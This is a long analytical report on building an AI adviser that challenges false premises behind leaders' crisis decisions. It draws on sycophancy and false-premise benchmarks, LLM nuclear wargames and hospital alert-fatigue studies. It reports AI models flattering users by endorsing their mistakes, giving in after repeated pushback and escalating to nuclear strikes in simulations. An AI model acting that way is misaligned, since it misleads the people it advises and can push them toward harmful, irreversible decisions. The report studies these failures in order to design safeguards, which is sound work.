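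Reward models don't always score agreement above correction. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user held a mistaken belief, generated 64 answers that endorsed each mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answers increased agreement with the user's mistake on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

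Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question rates the answer, because that person may share the misconception. They did not test this, but the risk is reason enough for a headquarters not to tune its adviser on ratings from the leaders it is meant to challenge.

### What tests of false premises have found

Models differ widely in how often they notice that a question makes no sense. BullshitBench, a test described by the model-ranking site Arena, has 100 questions that use real technical terms in meaningless combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91 per cent of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48 per cent each, and GPT-4o-mini 2 per cent. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve the scores and lowered them in several model families, perhaps because developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive. In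 an earlier test, BrokenMath (2025), GPT-5 tried to prove false mathematical statements in 29 per cent of cases, according to *It agrees because you pushed back*. All these models now have successors, so the scores are a better guide to how much models vary than to the performance of those a headquarters could buy today.

Partly true premises are harder for models to handle. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports models' accuracy on questions that presuppose true, false or mixed claims about health. Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning on, was accurate on 82.5 per cent of the true claims, 70.7 per cent of the false ones and 7.1 per cent of the mixed ones. GPT-5 Mini, at its lowest reasoning setting, was accurate on 22.1 per cent of the mixed claims. Premises in a crisis are often partly true. For example, hackers may have entered the grid's network without causing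 the blackout.

BullshitBench contains no sensible questions, so a model that rejected everything would score 100 per cent. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested models on sound questions as well. In one experiment, they gave models individual premises from questions about cancer and from simple factual questions, and asked whether each premise was true. Their results for Gemini 3 Flash can be used to calculate a hit rate, the share of false premises it rejected, and a false-challenge rate, the share of true premises it rejected.

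| Premises and set-up | Hit rate | False-challenge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no documents | 93% | 67% |
| Cancer, no documents, extended reasoning | 98% | 78% |
| Simple facts, all documents, extended reasoning | 97% | 49% |
| Simple facts, web search | 94% | 24% |

A commander who starts with 15 per cent doubt about a premise should raise his doubt only to about 20 per cent after a challenge from an adviser with the rates in the top row, even though the hit rates look excellent. If the adviser has the rates in the bottom row, he should raise it to about 41 per cent.

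Wang and colleagues trace the false challenges to weak fact-checking, in which models reject premises they can't verify. That would do serious damage in the first hour of a crisis, when staff can verify very little. The adviser's instructions should therefore allow a challenge only when the evidence contradicts a premise or a rival account explains the evidence better, and not just because nobody has confirmed the premise.

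Models that were not told to look for false premises rarely caught one. Wang and colleagues read 100 real chatbot questions and estimated that false premises occur in about 13 per cent of ordinary use. When they weighted the scores by that rate, these models still did best overall. The weighting treats a missed false premise and a needless correction as equally bad. A headquarters that fears an unjustified strike more than a short delay would weight the two errors differently and might choose another set-up.

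A low false-challenge rate is possible, at least on easier material. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tested models on questions about images and found that they wrongly corrected true premises only about 1 per cent of the time. Having the evidence in view may well have helped, which is a reason to give an adviser the grid's raw logs as well as the staff's summary.

Buyers should also be wary of perfect scores. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran an older sycophancy test on recent models and concluded that it could no longer tell them apart, because 22 of 24 results were 0 per cent.

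### How models read simulated crises

Questions about cat names and cancer myths are very different from the decisions leaders face in a border crisis. Simulated crises are more similar, although the models in them usually play the leaders rather than advise them.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise a US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, in which a new AI-enabled weapon misfires. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated such teams in separate games. The experts and the models chose about half of the 21 possible actions at similar rates. On the others, the models differed from the experts and from one another, and could be more aggressive. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

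The models also wrote discussions among their imaginary team members, who kept up what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. These models are obsolete, but a headquarters should test the model it means to use before assuming that a debate written by that model alone amounts to a second opinion.

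In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move and chose its own from a ladder of actions running from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored at 1,000. Claude's median peak score was around 850 with or without a deadline. GPT-5.2's was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 64 to 86 per cent of games, depending on the model, and no model chose any of the eight concessions available.

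For an adviser, forecasts matter more than moves because a forecast depends on how the model interprets the other side. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average and Gemini's by 149. Some forecasts failed badly near deadlines. With one turn left in a game it was winning, Claude took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign that its resolve "may be cracking", but GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike" but still forecast only a threat, and GPT-5.2 launched the strike.

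Gemini's written assessment contained the warning, but its forecast did not reflect it. A leader who saw only the forecast would not have known about the danger, so an adviser should always show the strongest evidence against its own reading. Payne's results also suggest testing an adviser with and without a deadline, since a model that seems cautious without time pressure may behave quite differently under it. He can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with, and 21 games is a small sample.

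It is unclear whether escalation of this sort comes from the models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier study by Rivera and colleagues, which found that all five models it tested were prone to sudden escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected the same result but at first did not see it. They had AI players act out a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players avoided war, even after Red acquired new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes came only when the analysts gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

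League and Dawson suspect that objectives drive escalation more than any disposition in the model, but they ran each version only a few times and say they can't settle the matter. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's picked from a menu. League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times, with a single fixed version of a model, to separate these causes.

If they are right, a model given the government's aims along with the evidence might lean towards a reading that suits those aims. That goes beyond their results, which concern moves, not beliefs. Still, it takes little effort to ask the adviser what caused the blackout before telling it what the prime minister wants to do.

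None of this justifies trusting a model's reading of a crisis because it has done well in wargames, or dismissing it because another model started a nuclear war in one. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames run with language models should not inform crisis response without an auditable safety case, and that for now they are useful for finding out how the models fail.

### Four design choices

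Either the assistant that drafts the prime minister's options or a separate challenger could dispute her premise. A single adviser has the whole conversation, including the staff's reasons for believing in an attack, and the staff have only one system to watch. But that conversation also includes an hour of orders showing what the user wants, which puts pressure on the model to agree. A challenger that receives only the evidence and the logged premise is free of that pressure. Results from Dubois and colleagues give some support to using a separate challenger. They tested one arrangement in which a model rewrote the user's statement as a question before answering it, and another in which a separate model did the rewriting and passed on only the question. Both reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and the separate rewriter reduced it most.

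The same result supports asking a neutral question instead of repeating the leader's framing. "They have taken down our grid" becomes "What caused the outage?", and a staff officer compares the adviser's answer with the logged premise. The leader's words can contain information, though. The prime minister may be sure because of a telephone call that isn't in any log, so the rewriter should mention the call but leave out how sure the prime minister is.

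When the leader's framing has to stay, the adviser can consider the opposite premise before it answers. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested this with six models on contested questions from debate websites. It used a scale where 1 means a model is ten times as likely to give an answer when the user hints at it as when the user hints against it. When users sounded certain, considering the opposite premise lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to go against the user, and this step made it do so even more.

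An AI adviser instructed always to dissent will put the opposing case, as a human devil's advocate would. But the leader learns nothing from the challenge, knowing that it would have come whatever the evidence. Even a milder instruction can overshoot. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge cases in which the user was one of the parties. GPT-4.1 became biased against the user when told not to be sycophantic, while Qwen2.5-7B still favoured the user under every instruction tested.

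Setting a confidence level for dissent avoids this only if the model's confidence tracks the truth. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested this on real questions from Reddit. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B whether the premises were sound, it gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and questions with false premises 0.84. In the smaller models, a threshold strict enough to stop most of the false-premise questions also stopped 75 to 91 per cent of the sound ones, so an adviser built that way would challenge most premises, sound or not.

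As a reasonable compromise, the adviser could write the best case against the premise every time for the staff to read, but send the leader a challenge only if it scores above a threshold that has separated false premises from true ones in past cases. The model's statement that it is "80 per cent sure" cannot replace that test against past cases.

A challenger built on the same language model that helps write the staff's assessments may repeat that model's mistakes. League and Dawson compare running one model repeatedly to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Suppose the staff's model and the challenger each miss 30 per cent of false premises. Both will miss 9 per cent of false premises if their misses are unrelated, and 30 per cent if their misses are identical.

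Payne's three models behaved differently enough to make a second developer's model worth trying. But models from different developers may have learned from much the same text, so the headquarters should count how many false premises both models miss. Using one model avoids a second security approval, and a classified network may offer little choice. If the headquarters uses one model, the best way to make the challenger more independent is probably to give it evidence that the staff's model has not been given.

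### Testing the adviser on past cases

For each past decision, testers need the premise, the evidence the staff had at the time and an outcome that shows whether the premise was true. They give the adviser the evidence and the leader's message, and record whether it challenges the premise. They also need a rule for vague replies. Arena's graders have a separate category for answers that flag a problem and then carry on with the premise. When the leader has only minutes, such an answer should count as no challenge.

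Suppose the testers collect 200 cases, 40 with false premises and 160 with true ones. If the adviser challenges 28 of the false premises and 16 of the true ones, its hit rate is 28 ÷ 40, or 70 per cent, and its false-challenge rate is 16 ÷ 160, or 10 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 55 to 82 per cent for the hit rate and about 6 to 16 per cent for the false-challenge rate. The true premises will mostly have to come from exercises and routine alerts, because a correct judgement seldom leads to an inquiry.

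The model's training data may include the outcome of a famous case. Mentioning an American cruiser, an aircraft out of Bandar Abbas and July 1988 in a file is enough to identify Iran Air Flight 655, and a model trained on accounts of the disaster can challenge the premise from memory. League and Dawson saw something similar in Napoleonic wargames, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game.

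Suppose the adviser recognises 20 of the 40 cases with false premises and challenges all of them, but challenges only 8 of the 20 that it doesn't recognise. Its hit rate on the test is 70 per cent, but in a new crisis, which it can't recognise, we should expect a hit rate of 40 per cent.

The safest test cases happened after the model's training ended or never became public. Testers can disguise older cases by changing names, dates and equipment, then discard any that the model can still identify when asked. They can also write a second version of each case in which the decisive evidence points the other way. In the second version of the *Vincennes* case, the tapes would show a descending aircraft with a military transponder code. An adviser that still identifies the aircraft as an airliner is either relying on memory or disputing every premise.

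Hindsight can also enter through the test file. Investigators put the decisive facts first and leave out much of the noise, whereas the *Vincennes* crew heard a stream of wrong altitudes. The file should include the false reports in their original order. The resulting rates apply only to the model version and instructions tested, so changing either means running the test again.

### Signs of failure

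Some faults appear only over a longer exchange, or when testers run the same case twice with one thing changed.

- **The challenge vanishes when the user insists.** In all three models tested in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a wrong opinion pressed over several rounds overturned more answers that the model knew than a single statement did. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) reproduces a conversation in which a model corrects the myth that swimming straight after a meal causes dangerous cramps, holds out through three rounds of pushback and gives in on the fifth turn. A test that stops after one objection would have passed it. Some of this yielding may reflect real uncertainty and not flattery, as *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues, so testers should record how sure the adviser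 was before the user objected.
- **The challenge survives good evidence against it.** If engineers find malware in the substation's controls, the adviser should lower its estimate of an accident. One that holds firm against everything is no better than one that always gives way.
- **Only the first false premise draws a challenge.** Some models in *FPCO-Dialog* corrected noticeably less after the first false premise in a conversation. A crisis produces many premises, and the one that matters may come tenth.
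- **The reading changes when the evidence has not.** Testers can present one file with a calm message and a certain one, or with and without a deadline, and compare the answers.
- **The conclusion ignores a warning in the adviser's own analysis**, as Gemini's forecast did.
- **Challenges cluster where the file is thin.** The adviser is then probably treating missing proof as evidence that the premise is false.

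## Deciding when the adviser may interrupt or block a decision

When an adviser has tested well, someone still has to decide whether its challenges may interrupt a leader or block her orders. If every challenge interrupts her, she may stop reading them, and a wrong challenge that blocks an order may delay her defences. Hospitals have faced the same choice with their prescribing software for more than 20 years, and researchers have measured the results.

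### Medication alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, the software compares it with the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and test results, and warns of any conflict. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these warnings. Doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of them, depending on the study. Experts who checked the patients' records judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of the overrides appropriate.

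Neither rate means much without the other. Two studies of the same 36 primary care practices, attached to two Harvard teaching hospitals, show why using data from 2009 to 2011. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined alerts about dangerous drug interactions. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined alerts about drugs that can harm people with weak kidneys.

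| | Drug-interaction alerts | Kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of alerts** | 24,849 | 4,120 |
| **Override rate** | 60.2% | 78.2% |
| **Share of checked overrides that were appropriate** | 68.2% | 29.4% |
| **Implied share of all alerts that prescribers wrongly overrode** | About 19% | About 55% |

The override rates differ by less than a third, but prescribers wrongly dismissed nearly three times as large a share of the kidney alerts. The last row is only an estimate. Slight and colleagues checked 496 overrides, all from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and other prescribers may have judged better.

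A high share of appropriate responses can also hide poor handling of the alerts that matter. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department, of which only 28 were clinically relevant. Doctors responded appropriately to 92.4 per cent of all the alerts, mostly by ignoring irrelevant ones, but to only 13 of the 28 relevant ones. The researchers had picked alerts that doctors often overrode, so the system as a whole may do better.

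Park and colleagues also found that the software's logs undercounted overrides. The logs listed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, but in at least 155 of those cases the doctor had gone ahead anyway, often by placing the same order again within 48 hours. A headquarters that counts a withdrawn order as an accepted challenge should check whether the order was reissued.

Newer studies show little improvement. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 alerts labelled "very severe" between 2019 and 2021. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports an override rate of 92.2 per cent for 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020.

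### How people learn to dismiss warnings

Alert burden is the number of warnings a person must deal with in a given time. In the Seoul department, about one medication order in ten set off an alert. When most alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who dismisses them all unread is usually right and saves a little time on each. But the alerts that matter look like the rest, so she dismisses those too. She seldom learns of these mistakes, because the harm may appear days later on another ward.

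Cho and colleagues' findings fit this account. The 40 prescribers who had received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5 per cent of them, while the rest overrode about 70 per cent of theirs. But those 40 prescribers may also have had different kinds of patients.

Volume can't be the whole explanation, though. The 1,718 prescribers in these practices received 197,288 medication alerts of all kinds in three years, fewer than 40 each per year on average. The hospitals had already removed many of the least useful drug-interaction alerts, and prescribers still overrode some that warned of serious injury. Leaders will probably keep reading challenges only if there are fewer of them, but having fewer won't ensure that they act on the right ones.

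A few rules often cause much of the alert burden. Eight drugs accounted for about three quarters of the overridden alerts that Slight and colleagues checked. One combination of blood thinners triggered almost half of the "very severe" alerts at the teaching hospital. An adviser's challenges could likewise come mostly from one unreliable sensor, and repairing it would then help more than raising the threshold for every challenge.

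### TREWS

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs are easy to mistake for something else, so a sepsis alert means that the doctor's working diagnosis may be wrong. This makes it more like a challenge than a medication alert is.

Johns Hopkins introduced the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which uses machine learning to detect sepsis, at five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington area. Its developers analysed how clinicians responded to it between April 2018 and March 2020. At one hospital, TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*.

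TREWS doesn't interrupt anyone. It places an icon beside the patient's name, and clicking it opens a page with the reasons for the alert, the estimated risks and the treatment so far. The page asks whether the patient has sepsis, but the doctor can carry on without answering. A nurse can also look at the alert first and pass it on. Before each launch, the team set the threshold so that the system would have caught 80 per cent of that hospital's past cases. They then ran it with the alerts hidden from staff to count them.

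TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them, including 82 per cent of the 9,805 that involved sepsis. Clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of the alerts, 53 per cent within an hour and 73 per cent within three. They confirmed 38 per cent of those they evaluated.

In the published counts, clinicians confirmed 71 per cent of the alerts they evaluated on patients who had sepsis and about 25 per cent of those on patients who did not. The ratio of these rates, a measure of how well clinicians told good alerts from bad, is 2.8, compared with about 1.2 in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues. It probably overstates the clinicians' ability somewhat, because the researchers identified sepsis afterwards partly from orders showing that a doctor suspected infection.

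The next table covers only patients who had sepsis, so every dismissal in it was a mistake. The percentages are adjusted for the other factors the researchers measured.

| Factor | Chance of an evaluation within three hours | Chance of dismissal once evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician worked in the emergency department** | 22% higher | 53% lower |
| **Clinician had evaluated another alert in the past 30 days** | 22% higher | 34% lower |
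| **Patient was over 70** | 6% higher | 31% lower |
| **Unit had received many alerts in the past day** | 6% lower | No clear difference |
| **Patient had few typical signs of sepsis** | No clear difference | 28% higher |
| **Patient was severely ill** | No clear difference | 46% higher |
| **Alert came in the evening or at night** | No clear difference | About 20% higher |

Patients with "few typical signs" had at most one of high blood lactate, an abnormal white cell count and an abnormal temperature. Doctors looked at alerts for these patients as promptly as at others but dismissed more of them. The difference in dismissals appears only after adjustment for other factors, so it is less certain than the effects of severity or experience.

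This result is still the most worrying one for anyone designing an adviser. A doctor who sees fever and high lactate may suspect sepsis without help, so the alert is most useful when those signs are missing. A challenge to a leader's premise nearly always comes when the visible signs don't support it, since the leader holds the premise because the visible evidence fits it. In the invented blackout, for example, everything on the prime minister's screen looks like an attack.

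*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises the results for 6,877 patients with sepsis. When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent.

That doesn't prove that confirming the alert saved them, because nobody assigned doctors at random to respond or not. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that an alert may have gone unanswered because the team was overwhelmed, which could harm patients with or without TREWS. Doctors also dismissed more alerts on severely ill patients, who were more likely to die anyway. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but only as far as the records captured them. The university and some of the researchers had a financial interest in the system.

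### Later sepsis alerts

Stronger causal evidence comes from a Saudi trial that used no machine learning. Five hospitals switched on a sepsis alert in 45 wards at different times, in random order. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, the trial covered about 60,000 adults. A simple bedside score triggered the alert, and the hospitals expected the patient's nurse and doctor to acknowledge it and document their response. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days with the alert. A critic in Sensible Medicine objects that the relative reduction in deaths made the result look more impressive than the absolute reduction did, and that the trial counted only deaths in hospital.

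Earlier randomised studies were too small to settle whether sepsis alerts reduce deaths. The seven published by June 2024 included 3,409 patients with sepsis, and their pooled odds ratio for death was 0.84 (confidence interval 0.60 to 1.18). *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a clearer result, a 19 per cent reduction in the risk of death, but most of those studies were presumably not randomised, since so few randomised studies existed.

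Alerts speed up treatment more reliably, though sometimes only slightly. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1 to 68.4 per cent, but the median wait fell by only four minutes. In another randomised study, a flag in the patient's record came with an automatic message to a pharmacist, and the median wait fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours.

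Some sepsis alert systems have failed. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, an outside test of one widely used commercial model found that it caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and that 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* examines the Epic Sepsis Model, which reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 per cent of cases. That figure fell to 53 per cent when the test used only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, because the model had partly learned to detect doctors' suspicions. Staff at one hospital system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the model's alerts in 2023.

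An AI adviser could get a similarly inflated score by challenging premises that the staff already doubted. Testers should therefore count a challenge as a hit only if it came before the staff showed signs of doubt, such as asking for a second check.

### Four levels of force

The Harvard practices used three levels of warning, depending on the danger. A possible minor interaction produced a passive note, a serious one required the doctor to give a reason for going ahead, and a life-threatening one blocked the prescription until the doctor stopped the other drug. Clinics in Kenya grade their alerts similarly, using traffic-light colours.

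| Level | What the leader must do | Main weakness | Suitable use in a headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passive note** | Nothing | Nobody may see it in time | Challenges to premises behind orders that are easy to reverse |
| **Interrupting alert** | Close it before continuing | Closing it soon becomes a habit | Challenges to premises behind orders already in preparation |
| **Required reason** | Explain the decision to proceed | The reason may be empty | Orders that are costly to reverse |
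| **Hard stop** | Meet a set condition, or get someone to release the order | It also delays correct orders | A few irreversible orders that can wait |

Making an alert more forceful doesn't guarantee that people will pay more attention to it. TREWS and the Seoul system both used passive alerts, but clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of TREWS alerts, while doctors in Seoul overrode nearly all of theirs. About a quarter of TREWS alerts concerned patients who had sepsis, whereas only 7 per cent of the alerts in the Seoul sample were relevant. The two studies measured different things, since clinicians may evaluate an alert and then dismiss it, but a passive alert can evidently hold people's attention if it is right often enough.

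A short deadline is a stronger reason to interrupt. Nearly half of all TREWS sepsis alerts were still unevaluated after an hour. That delay is sometimes acceptable when treating sepsis, but not when a prime minister will order a strike in fifteen minutes. A passive note to her is useful only if someone else has the job of watching for it.

### What override reasons reveal

Many of the reasons that prescribers choose for an override give reviewers little information, although asking for a reason seems a sensible compromise because it makes people think without taking the decision away from them. "Will monitor as recommended" was the most common reason in both the Harvard drug-interaction study and the Saudi one. Slight and colleagues checked 121 appropriate overrides in which the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, and found that the prescriber had done so in only 43.

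The reasons prescribers gave were also poor guides to whether an override was sound. In one analysis from the kidney study, prescribers chose "patient has tolerated this drug in the past" for 180 of the 250 overrides, and 32 per cent of those were appropriate, compared with 30 per cent overall. When they chose "other", only 15 per cent were appropriate.

A prescriber who leaves the explanation box empty may still have had a reason for the override. Slight and colleagues found 80 overrides marked "other" with no explanation, and in 70 of them the patient's notes contained a possible justification.

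A headquarters could ask a staff officer to enter the observation that best rules out the adviser's account, with its source and time. This would be easier to check than "intelligence supports the decision" chosen from a menu. For example, if the entry is "Border radar tracked six aircraft crossing at 02:09", another officer can look at the radar. If the entry is a promise, such as "will confirm with the grid operator", it should name the person responsible and a deadline, and the system should remind that person. Hospitals have not tested this version, and it would still fail if staff learned to paste the same sentence every time.

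### The warfarin trial

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of an alert that came close to a hard stop. Warfarin prevents blood clots but is much more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already telephoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians went ahead anyway.

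Starting in August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all resident doctors, to a new alert or to the usual telephone call. The alert blocked the order, and a clinician who still wanted the antibiotic had to call the pharmacy or record that the drug was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

After 57 per cent of the 194 alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the comparison group, the software only recorded when it would have shown an alert, and the figure was 13.5 per cent of 148 occasions. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

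The university's ethics board initially questioned whether it was right to withhold such an obviously useful alert from the comparison group. After six months, it stopped the trial because the alert had disrupted four patients' treatment. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four was harmed. But the alerts concerned only 52 patients, so the block disrupted treatment for about one in 13.

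Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the alert's benefits outweighed these delays, since nobody had worked out how much bleeding it prevented. A telephone call could have released an order in minutes, yet three of the delays lasted a day or more. A headquarters that blocks an order should therefore make one named person responsible for that order until someone releases or cancels it.

### An allowance of challenges per watch

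Suppose the small country's air force staff log 40 premises in each eight-hour watch. During a crisis, 15 per cent of the premises are false, as in the earlier example, but on a routine watch only 2 per cent are. At its normal threshold, the adviser disputes 70 per cent of false premises and 10 per cent of true ones. At a stricter threshold, where it needs stronger evidence before a challenge, it disputes 50 per cent of false premises and 2 per cent of true ones.

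| Threshold | Kind of watch | Challenges per watch | Share that are correct | False premises missed per watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | Crisis | 7.6 | 55% | 1.8 |
| **Normal** | Routine | 4.5 | 12.5% | 0.2 |
| **Strict** | Crisis | 3.7 | 82% | 3.0 |
| **Strict** | Routine | 1.2 | 34% | 0.4 |

On routine watches, seven out of eight challenges at the normal threshold would be wrong, which is about as bad as the commercial sepsis model that was right 12 per cent of the time. Staff would also form their habits on routine watches, so they could enter a crisis already used to dismissing the adviser, when more than half of its challenges would be correct. It would be better to use the strict threshold on routine watches and the normal one in a crisis, and to tell everyone when the setting changes.

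The commander needs a smaller allowance of challenges than the staff. If he can spare 12 minutes per watch and each challenge takes four, he can deal with three. Suppose that 10 of the 40 premises support orders that are hard to reverse. In a crisis, the adviser would challenge about two of these per watch and send those challenges to the commander. It would send the other five or six challenges to a duty officer as passive notes. An adviser with a false-challenge rate of 40 per cent would challenge four or five of the same ten premises and exceed the commander's allowance.

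These are averages. If the challenges were independent, about one crisis watch in ten would bring the commander more than three. The software should not suppress the fourth just because it came last, since it may be the most important. The duty officer can rank the challenges by how much a pause could save, send the top three to the commander and deal with the others. Challenges that rest on the same doubtful feed should count as one.

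No study has established the right allowance for a military commander or a prime minister. The allowance of three used here is based on assumed times, which a headquarters can replace with times measured in its own exercises.

### Decisions that could bear a block

If an AI adviser could block an order that no human could release, it would be making part of the decision itself. Someone in the headquarters must therefore have the power to lift any block. Blocking makes sense only where a mistake would be permanent, a delay would do little harm, and someone can check the premise during that delay.

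A planned strike on a fixed site is the best candidate for a block. The software could hold the order until an officer confirms that recent images match the target's description on the map. Such a rule might have helped at Minab, where satellite images contradicted the map. The rule would apply to every such target, whether or not the adviser had challenged it, so it wouldn't depend on the adviser's judgement.

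The prime minister's strike on the radars is a harder case because pausing becomes more dangerous as the crisis develops. A five-minute hold could be worthwhile only before her forces come under attack. Calling up reserves or closing the airspace is disruptive but reversible, so an interrupting alert is probably enough.

The adviser should never block an act of immediate self-defence, because there may be no time to lift a mistaken block. Someone assigned to read the captain of the *Vincennes* the correct altitude would have served him better than a block.

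Unlike a hospital, a headquarters also has to worry about an enemy setting off its alerts. A government that knew its opponent's adviser could hold up an order would have a reason to feed that adviser false evidence. A headquarters therefore has to protect the adviser's data more carefully as it gives the adviser more power to delay or block decisions.

### When nobody answers

Clinicians never evaluated 11 per cent of TREWS alerts and took hours to evaluate many of the others. A headquarters should expect some of its adviser's challenges to go unanswered too, and decide in advance whether an order goes ahead when that happens. Letting the order go ahead means people can ignore the adviser without consequence, but holding it gives the adviser a veto whenever the leader is busy.

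Whether an unanswered challenge puts an order on hold should depend on the order. A planned strike on a fixed site could be held, because the site will still be there in an hour. A defensive order should proceed. In both cases the log should record "no answer" separately from a deliberate override, since the leader may never have seen the challenge.

The challenge should go to someone else before the deadline. Several hospital systems work this way, although the evidence is indirect. In the randomised study that paired a sepsis flag with a message to a pharmacist, patients received antibiotics sooner, but the study can't separate the effect of the flag from that of the message. At the teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2 per cent of "very severe" alerts, pharmacists made recommendations on only 3.2 per cent of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2 per cent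 of them. The pharmacists had removed the irrelevant alerts first, and they may also have been more persuasive than a pop-up.

A more forceful arrangement bypasses the first decision-maker. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, Cheng (2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically called a hospital's emergency team when a patient seemed to be deteriorating. These calls were associated with fewer deaths, but also with more work for the emergency team.

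Suppose the strike on the radars is due at 02:30 and the adviser challenges its premise at 02:18. If the prime minister hasn't answered by 02:21, the challenge goes to her deputy. At 02:24 it goes to the duty officer, who calls the substation and takes the engineer's answer to the prime minister in person. The officer needs permission to interrupt her but doesn't need authority to cancel the strike.

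### Signs that the threshold is wrong

If leaders close challenges within a second or two, or reject correct and wrong ones at the same rate, the adviser is probably interrupting too often. Before raising the threshold for interrupting, the staff should check whether most of the challenges come from one feed or concern one kind of premise, because a higher threshold would also suppress useful challenges.

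A threshold set too high is harder to notice than one set too low, because a false premise the adviser misses leaves no alert in the log. Reviews after each exercise or incident should list the premises that turned out to be false and count how many the adviser did not challenge. The threshold may also be too high if the adviser's challenges regularly arrive after the staff have begun to doubt the premise themselves.

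Other signs suggest that the level of force is wrong, which moving the threshold won't correct. Staff may telephone orders through to avoid the software, enter whatever reason clears the screen, or withdraw an order and resubmit it a few minutes later. The most serious sign is a delay to an order whose premise was true. The Pennsylvania researchers found such delays because they looked for them every month. A headquarters that uses a block should look just as regularly, and include delays that caused no harm.

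## Wording the challenge and choosing when the leader sees it

A challenge that reaches the leader can still fail because it arrives at the wrong moment or is badly worded. A headquarters can have the leader commit to a view before she sees the adviser's, show her the adviser's view first, or let her work through the evidence with the adviser as it comes in. Most experiments on these approaches involve clinicians or members of the public. Those with clinicians are more useful here because a diagnosis is a kind of premise.

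### Making people think before they accept advice

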